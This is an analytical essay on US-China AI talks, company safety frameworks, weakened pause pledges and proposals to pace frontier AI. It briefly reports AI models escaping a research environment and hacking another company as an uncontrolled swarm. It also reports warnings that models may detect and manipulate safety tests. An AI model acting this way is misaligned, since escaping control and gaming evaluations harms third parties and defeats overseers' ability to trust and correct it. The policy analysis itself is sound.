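*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) answers the common charge that a deal with Beijing is naive, in terms meant to appeal to the Trump administration. It argues that the United States cannot keep powerful AI out of Chinese hands. Chip restrictions only delay China's access, and each tenfold increase in computing power improves performance much less than tenfold, so even a large hardware advantage will not keep China far behind. If China is going to have dangerous systems anyway, American safety depends partly on how carefully China handles them, and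 the United States would be protecting itself by reaching an agreement on how to handle them.

They call for a "dual-track" strategy, in which Washington competes to lead in AI while bargaining with Beijing over the risks both countries face. They think Trump may be well placed to do this because in his first term he based deals more on shared interests than on shared values. If Washington no longer gives priority to a liberal international order, it has one less source of conflict with Beijing. They also argue that a reputation for safety could make American products more attractive abroad.

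Former American officials have argued for dialogue on more competitive grounds. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said at an event that dialogue shows Washington where Chinese AI is going and where it is vulnerable. Without it, she said, the United States would lose the ability to understand those vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it." This argument is an effective answer to domestic critics who see dialogue as weakness. But Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a good reason to reveal as little as possible.

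The self-protection argument is the strongest of these because it does not require anyone to believe in China's good faith. Brundage and Werner are less persuasive about reassurance. They want Washington to signal that it will not use AI to threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Otherwise, they warn, Beijing might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or merge its AI industry into a national champion. The warning is plausible, but many of those who make the charge of weakness would see the promise itself as a concession. Brundage and Werner also acknowledge that safety and capability are hard to separate. A technique that makes a model more reliable, for instance, also makes it more useful to an army.

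### The talks from Geneva to Washington

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet for a second round under Biden.

When they met in Lima that November, Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their published accounts. The United States, Britain and France had already taken this position in 2022. The Lima statement contained no means of checking compliance, and it required little change from either government, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine make that decision.

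Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit reports that the two leaders endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and lists detailed commitments on aircraft, beef and poultry, but it does not mention AI. Chow reports that the governments agreed after the summit to hold new talks on AI safety, though they had announced few details by July. Officials in both countries had become more worried since April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. That jump in capability made talks look more urgent, whereas DeepSeek's R1 had prompted calls for deregulation.

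Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York before the Washington summit in September. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already discussed AI in Geneva. Trump was publicly dismissive, writing on the morning of the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is," that China took the same position, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, standing beside him, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

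The summit nevertheless produced the first new AI commitments between the two governments since Lima. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which gives the Chinese version, lists the same two items and a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

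Neither version explains how the channel will work. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

### A change of name

The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." Trump says he prefers the new term because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake."

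The term "SI" is confusing because in the American documents it means AI, not superintelligence in the researchers' sense. The SI Dialogue is therefore a forum about AI in general, although its members could discuss machines that surpass humanity.

China's list of outcomes does not mention the change of name and uses "AI" throughout. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; Yang and Wang, 2026), Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the later Shenzhen summit, uses both terms. It paraphrases Trump as wanting more cooperation on 超级智能 ("super intelligence") and Xi as wanting to guard against the risks of 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). Beijing seems willing to translate Trump's term without adopting it.

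The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but it would matter a great deal for an arms-control-style limit. Negotiators who wanted to restrict the development of superintelligence would first have to agree on what it is, which is harder if one government uses the same term for an ordinary chatbot.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. No published text defines either phrase, so nobody outside the two governments can say what the agreement, if there is one, requires. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI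 regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at length. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

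China's account is much more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for better communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability." Neither this report nor the Chinese-language one mentions guardrails, military AI, the incident channel or a session of the new dialogue.

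| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology (September) | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout, with no mention of a change |
| Dialogue (September) | In writing: next exchange "by November" | In writing: next exchange "in November" |
| Incident channel (September) | In writing: for "SI incidents" | In writing: for "AI incidents" |
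| Guardrails (November) | Spoken remarks only | No mention |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Spoken remarks only | No mention, only a general call for human control of AI |

The two governments' accounts of September therefore agree on nearly everything except the name. Their accounts of November do not contradict each other, but only the American side has claimed the two most striking results. The public evidence does not show whether Beijing accepted the military principle and saw no need to publicise it, or Bessent presented a general conversation as an agreement.

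Even Bessent's words leave room for dispute. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes," then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions." The second, narrower version would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a human had launched the operation. The first is also weak, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is "involved." Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

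Compared with Lima, then, the subject has grown from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general, but the commitment is less firmly recorded.

### Two agreements from the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar during détente, the easing of tension between them in the 1970s. Some of their agreements lasted much longer than others.

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that some collided. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after a low pass near an American aircraft carrier. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which did not limit the size of either fleet. It required ships following the other side's vessels to keep a safe distance and banned crews from simulating attacks by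 aiming guns or missiles at them. Officers from both navies would also meet every year to review complaints.

The agreement outlived détente. Officers kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and the agreement survived a confrontation in the Black Sea in 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones. In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones attributed much of its success to the navies' shared interest in avoiding accidents and to discreet meetings between professionals.

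SALT II, the second treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, fared worse. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. It would have limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, and later to 2,250. American critics said it left the Soviet Union with an advantage in very large missiles. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and the Senate never voted on it.

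Several differences help to explain the two outcomes:

- The naval agreement regulated behaviour, while SALT II limited the weapons themselves. Any ceiling on weapons invites an argument about who comes out ahead.
- A captain could see at once if another ship broke the rules, and could complain through a channel that both navies used. SALT II depended on satellites and on disputed estimates of what Soviet missiles could do.
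- The naval agreement needed no vote in the Senate. SALT II needed two-thirds of the senators, so opponents could make it pay for everything else the Soviet Union did.

Some agreements that set real limits have lasted, as more modest ones have. Both sides broadly kept to SALT II's ceilings until 1986, although it never came into force. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed in the same week as the naval agreement, limited a weapon both countries were building. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Many officials on both sides had come to think that a race to build missile defences would be ruinously expensive and leave nobody safer. The two sides could give up the race because they no longer expected to gain much by winning it.

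Like the naval agreement, the new AI incident channel regulates behaviour without setting caps. But both crews know when two ships collide, whereas an AI accident may happen inside a company's data centre, where the other government cannot see it and the company's own government may not hear of it. Reporting an accident could also expose a weakness or reveal a secret capability, so the temptation to stay silent will be strongest for the accidents where a warning matters most.

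### Why a slowdown does not fit easily

Rudd put technology on the list of things the two countries should compete over. That makes the frame well suited to confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and incident notices, which reduce the risk of misreading a rival. A mutual slowdown, by contrast, would require each side to hold back in a contest that the frame accepts.

After the Washington summit, analysts told ABC News that out-of-control AI threatens both the United States and China, but that substantial cooperation is unlikely soon because both treat AI as central to their economic and military rivalry (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said this makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together."

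Bessent made the same separation when he defended the Shenzhen agreement. He said that requiring a human in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He could hold both positions because the military rule does not affect that lead. A slowdown could not be defended in the same way, because it would affect competition.

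Safety standards fall in between. A shared test for whether a model can help terrorists make a pathogen would not cap general capability, and it addresses a danger that neither side wants. Brundage and Werner suggest that governments might learn from the Frontier Model Forum, through which AI companies work together on safety. The main political obstacle is opposition to regulation itself. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, so his administration may see even a test that loses America no ground to China as the start of such a scheme.

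Advocates of a slowdown could try to recast frontier AI as a shared danger rather than something to compete over. Xi's repeated statements about human control suggest that loss of control is already treated as a shared danger, at least in words. Neither leader has concluded that the pace of development is part of the danger. To do so, they would have to believe that even a single competitor that looks careful could cause a disaster, and a hotline would not persuade them of that.

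A hotline may even weaken the case for slowing down. If leaders think they can contain a crisis, a race between both sides looks less frightening. In the worked example, better crisis management turned the game from chicken into a prisoner's dilemma in this way. Chinese officials have long voiced a related suspicion that military channels mainly help American forces operate near China's coast at less risk. The added temptation to race is a poor reason to refuse a hotline, since an accidental war would be far worse. But people who want a slowdown should not count a hotline as part of one.

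### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

Supporters of managed competition reply that negotiators start with easier agreements. Officials who have handled a minor incident together know whom to call, and each side has some evidence of whether the other keeps its word. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a modest version of this argument from analysts, who said the September summit brought no major breakthrough but set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. The analysts who spoke to ABC News also thought small steps could lead to deeper ties as AI spreads.

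Nuclear history offers some support. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but the Senate did not approve it for years, partly because many Americans doubted that their country could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Brundage and Werner recommend as a model for AI, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The two governments then agreed on new inspection rules, and the Senate approved the treaty in 1990. Similarly, the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspections of its military exercises in 1986 and much more intrusive inspections of its missile bases a year later.

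However, the timing makes cause and effect hard to separate. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted to end the arms race. He might have accepted the larger agreements without the smaller ones. Under Brezhnev, seven years of successful naval meetings were not enough to get SALT II ratified.

China's record gives more reason for caution. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled several military dialogues, including talks on safety at sea. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Soviet and American officers kept their naval channel separate from the wider quarrel, but Beijing has repeatedly cut off such channels to show its displeasure. It could do the same to an AI dialogue in the next crisis over Taiwan, when the two sides would need it.

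The AI talks have been too brief to settle the matter. Geneva led to no second meeting before Biden left office, so that attempt did not outlast his presidency. But the subject came up again under Trump, who had revoked Biden's order on AI and dislikes international regulation. That suggests the shared interest is real, even if each set of talks is fragile. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remain open. These disputes have not yet stopped the dialogue, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

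Small agreements probably help most when they let the two sides practise what a larger one would require. A slowdown or a ceiling on AI would require each side to check what the other is doing. Brundage and Werner expect this to involve tracking the use of computing power. In a small joint trial, each country could monitor a single data centre in the other, and engineers would learn whether such monitoring works. The incident channel gives the two sides no practice in checking each other, because each government decides for itself what to report.

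## A race to the top on safety

A race to the top can start without the agreement between two governments that managed competition needs, because it relies on companies competing over safety as they already compete over price and speed. If the most careful company does well, its rivals copy it and the common standard rises.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done more than any other company to promote this idea. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough.

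### How one company could pull up the others

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the fullest account of the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In his version, Anthropic builds frontier models, tries to do so more carefully than its rivals, and succeeds commercially. Other companies then see that they can afford the same care, and have reasons to take it. Amodei says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

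The influence could spread in four ways:

- Customers can reward a safer product or complain about an unreliable one. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive promised on a Sunday that some fixes would come the same day, an example used in *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a post on LessWrong.
- Recruits can choose the more careful employer. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.
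- Rivals can copy published techniques and policies, usually for much less than it would cost to invent their own.
- Legislators can require everyone to do what a leading company already does. Opponents then find it hard to argue that the practice is impossible.

Customers and recruits can also work against a race to the top. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and the company lost the contract when it refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of caring more about beating each other than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

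### When safety pays for itself

Suppose a safeguard delays a product and costs a firm 5 percent of its revenue, but buyers who can observe the safeguard will pay 10 percent more for the product. The firm breaks even if those buyers account for half of its sales. If they account for only 20 percent, the firm gains 2 percent, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it drops the safeguard. If they account for 60 percent, it gains 6 percent and keeps the safeguard.

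Competition therefore rewards safety only when enough buyers can see it, they value it enough, and it costs little enough to provide. Published research lowers the cost. If a rival can copy the safeguard for 1.5 percent of revenue, it is worth adopting even when only 20 percent of buyers can see it.

But openness cannot make a safeguard profitable if it costs more than buyers will pay for it. If this one cost 15 percent of revenue, the firm would drop it even if every buyer could see it, because buyers will pay at most 10 percent more.

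Buyers also pay mainly for what protects them. A hospital benefits directly from a model that makes fewer mistakes. If the developer becomes less likely to lose control of a future model, everyone benefits, including people who bought from a competitor, so the hospital has little reason to pay extra for that.

### Why loss of control is hard to observe

Customers learn whether a product is reliable by using it. They can't easily test its safeguards against misuse, but specialists can, by trying to trick a model into explaining how to make a weapon and counting how often they succeed.

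The danger of the underlying model is harder to measure. In a post on its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to show that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would give better evidence, but by the time a trial ends, the company has built more powerful models.

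The risk of losing control of an AI system is also difficult to test for, because a model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing." It adds that they may one day do much of the research behind a company's risk assessments, which would give people reason to doubt the evidence.

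Much of the danger also arises before customers have a product to judge, because a company may use a model for its own research long before releasing it. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a research environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its training for two weeks and tightening its controls, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). Customers might never have heard of the incident if the models had stayed inside OpenAI's own network.

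Independent evaluators could narrow this gap. Anthropic has begun to give them the kind of access its employees have, and Amodei wants governments to require the same of other developers. Buyers would still have to trust the evaluators, but would no longer depend entirely on the company's word.

### How safety frameworks spread

The best evidence for a race to the top is the spread of company safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to add stronger safeguards, or pause if it could not add them in time.

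OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed the next May. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted one since Anthropic did. Anthropic also credits its policy with speeding up its own work on safeguards, including filters that block questions about biological weapons.

Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators could also explain why rivals adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Meta's case supports him. *Don't rely on a race to the top* cites the 17 months between Anthropic's framework and Meta's as a sign that the race is slow. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies had promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic had already shown what a framework could look like, but Meta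 published its own only that February, when the governments' deadline arrived.

### The retreat from promises to pause

The frameworks had a weak point from the start. Anthropic's first policy let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer heading for catastrophe. In October 2024, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any case in which a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025.

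In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to pause. It gave several reasons:

- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act.
- American politics had turned against regulation, and the federal government had done little about AI safety.
- One company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to provide alone. RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible."
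- If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic conceded that the last of these situations had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

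Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to report regularly on the risks of its models. It also made some commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model has contained the risk of catastrophe, it will do at least as well, delaying its own models if necessary. It will also delay them while it has a clear lead. If a rival finds a much better safeguard, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it if it can do so at a similar cost, but won't necessarily delay its models.

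Before the change, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could relax them if a rival was careless. It now begins with looser ones and tightens them if its rivals are careful or far behind. This resembles the assurance game, in which each side holds back if it expects the other to. But Anthropic promises to match careful rivals only if all of them are careful, so a single careless one releases it from the promise.

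Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and then warmed to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do. But Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. In April, Anthropic (2026) added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but any company is free to do that, and the clarification gives rivals nothing to rely on.

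Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Companies that imitate one another can lower standards as well as raise them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

### How the companies compare

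By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, some by making the promises depend on what competitors did, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on an American school scale.

| Company | Overall grade | Previous overall grade | Safety framework | Existential safety |
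|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | F |

Since the winter 2025 edition, Meta has improved, but OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have all received lower grades. If the leaders were pushing the rest to improve, the companies at the bottom should be improving. Existential safety, which includes a company's plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, is the weakest area across the industry, as one would expect if competition rewards only the kinds of safety that outsiders can see.

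The grades are a rough guide. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and several of the graders share its concerns. The graders relied largely on public documents, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so some of the gap in grades may reflect missing answers rather than carelessness. Mistral objects that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because customers can add their own safeguards. The institute has also added two measures of harm since the last edition, which makes small changes in the overall grade hard to interpret. The dropped promises to pause are firmer evidence, since anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

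### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

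The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. They also include Nate Soares, who wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of accelerating AI. The signatories clearly distrust Anthropic's claim to be the responsible company, but with such different aims they can hardly agree on what it should do instead.

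Amodei assumes that many companies and countries can build powerful AI, so Anthropic could not prevent it by leaving the field. By staying at the frontier, he argues, Anthropic can develop safety techniques that others copy, keep talented people working on safety and show lawmakers what is practical. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The lost Pentagon contract is one public example.

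He concedes the main difficulty, which is that the company at the front has the most influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presses this point, alleging that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and that it later did. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an extra competitor usually makes disaster more likely, and a careful company that joins the race still adds to the number of competitors.

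The two sides are partly answering different questions. The signatories judge Anthropic against what safety would require, while Amodei compares the world with Anthropic to the world without it. Each side can cite the July grades, since Anthropic came first overall but got only a D+ for existential safety. "Quietly" is a poor description of how the company weakened its pledges, because it published the February change with a long explanation. But Amodei's claim that Anthropic has reduced the total risk is very hard to check, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic.

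### Turning good practice into law

A law can keep a standard in place after competition stops rewarding it. If every developer must bear the 5 percent cost in the example, none of them gains an advantage by dropping the safeguard. California and the European Union have written parts of the company frameworks into their rules.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a very high threshold of computing power. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is about eight minutes of revenue at the $65 billion a year Anthropic was reportedly earning in August 2026.

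SB 53 makes companies keep the promises they have published, but it lets them choose what to promise. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause. The law mainly helps by making safety easier to observe. In the example, that could move a firm from 20 percent of buyers toward 60.

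Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most powerful models decide in advance how much risk to society they will accept, and promise to proceed with a model only if its risks stay within that limit. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act allowed the European Commission to fine these developers from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be nearly $2 billion for Anthropic.

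The code comes closer to replacing the lost promises to pause, although each company still sets its own limit, subject to the Commission's scrutiny. It is too early to tell whether European rules achieve much. Mistral came last in the July index, but the institute stopped collecting evidence in early June, before the Commission could impose fines.

The American legal minimum is also less secure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Anthropic's own draft of a federal bill, which leaked, would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was not sure passing it would be better than passing nothing. A leading company can help turn its practice into law and later help replace that law with a weaker one.

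The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September 2026 six AI companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

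### Whether standards favour the largest companies

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture," or using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. The worry has some basis, because if compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic's revenue but 10 percent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million.

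Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the largest developers and favour smaller ones, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue. SB 53 does this with a threshold of $500 million. In the same example, a company just above the threshold would pay at most 1 percent of its revenue. The exemption weakens the charge of regulatory capture but leaves a gap, because a small company can build a dangerous model. The EU code avoids this gap by relying on a model's capabilities and computing power instead of its developer's revenue.

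The objection is stronger when large companies help to write rules in private. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House decided not to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, so that only selected companies would know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy. Secrecy also defeats much of the purpose of a race to the top, because buyers cannot reward a company for meeting a standard they have never seen.

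### Whether states can do the same

No government can require both the United States and China to adopt the better country's practice. Some of the other channels are still available to states, however. A large market can export its rules, because foreign companies must follow them to sell there and may find it simpler to follow them everywhere. The EU code has influenced American developers in this way. But companies can also withhold their products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its models out of Europe, citing uncertainty about regulation.

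Governments also copy each other's institutions. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more countries have since set up similar bodies. Copying a testing institute is relatively easy, but it does not oblige a government to stop a dangerous project.

Competition to write international standards is a less reliable route to safety. In July 2025 the White House's AI strategy called for exporting American AI and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Three days later, China's premier proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which Beijing hoped to base in Shanghai. Each government wanted other countries to adopt its approach, but neither needed the strictest rules to succeed. A country choosing a supplier may care more about price or performance, and a standard can favour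 the products of whoever wrote it. Anthropic's policy calls on countries to harmonise their rules because the company fears that they will otherwise compete to have the weakest.

The comparison with companies fails most clearly for military AI. A secret weapons project has no customers to impress, and a government that published its best safeguards might also reveal what the weapon can do. Rivals could still copy a technique that keeps a system under its operators' control, since each wants to control its own systems, but they would have little reason to copy a delay.

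### Standards without a slowdown

A race to the top can support safety standards, especially those that are cheap to meet and that outsiders can check. It also helps a company answer the charge that it is letting a rival win, because the company can point to customers who prefer the safer product. Law is needed for safeguards that cost more than buyers will pay and for dangers that buyers cannot see.

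A slowdown is much harder to support this way. Suppose a pause costs the firm in the example 30 percent of its revenue. Even if every buyer notices and pays 10 percent more, the firm still loses heavily. It may also lose customers and staff to rivals, and with them some of the influence that was supposed to raise those rivals' safety standards. The firm has to stay near the front to set an example, so it cannot pause for long if others keep going.

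Anthropic has recently tested this reasoning. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This was a real sacrifice for a company that had gone public 11 days earlier, and it shows that a leading company's convictions can sometimes outweigh its commercial incentives. But pausing release does not require pausing development. In his November essay, Amodei also asked for legislation to limit the speed of AI progress, which suggests that he does not expect Anthropic's example to be enough. The companies would also face legal risk if they agreed among themselves to slow down, since a lawsuit already accuses them of doing so illegally.

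## Slowing down while keeping a lead

A company that pauses alone soon loses its place to rivals, but a country that is well ahead could slow all its leading companies together and stay in front for a while. In this frame, the leading country gives up some of its lead by slowing down enough to make its AI systems safer. It protects the rest by guarding its secrets and denying its rival the best chips, and it bargains with the rival from a position of strength.

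The frame shares the arms-race assumption that it would be dangerous to let the other side get ahead, but not the conclusion that the leader must therefore go as fast as it can.

### From Aschenbrenner to Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case for this approach in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then improve extremely quickly. If a safety problem appeared during that period, a country with a two-year lead could stop and fix it, but a two-month lead would leave no time to do so. He therefore wanted American laboratories to protect themselves against Chinese spies at once, and the government to take charge of building superintelligence. He proposed that once it was clear that America and its allies would win, they offer China a share of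 the peaceful benefits if it gave up its own attempt.

This is an argument for speed as well as caution, since a country has to build a lead before it can spend one.

Amodei took a similar position in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology." He wrote that if democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. But he thought democracies could slow down modestly by denying their rivals chips and chipmaking equipment, then using the time this gained to build AI more carefully. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. The Decoder described another essay, from June, as Cold War logic because Amodei presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies behind export controls.

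### The September plan

By September, Amodei had decided it was time to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development much more than before, and the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had acted as a swarm, attacking targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

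His remedy is pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step and called on governments to require it of other companies.
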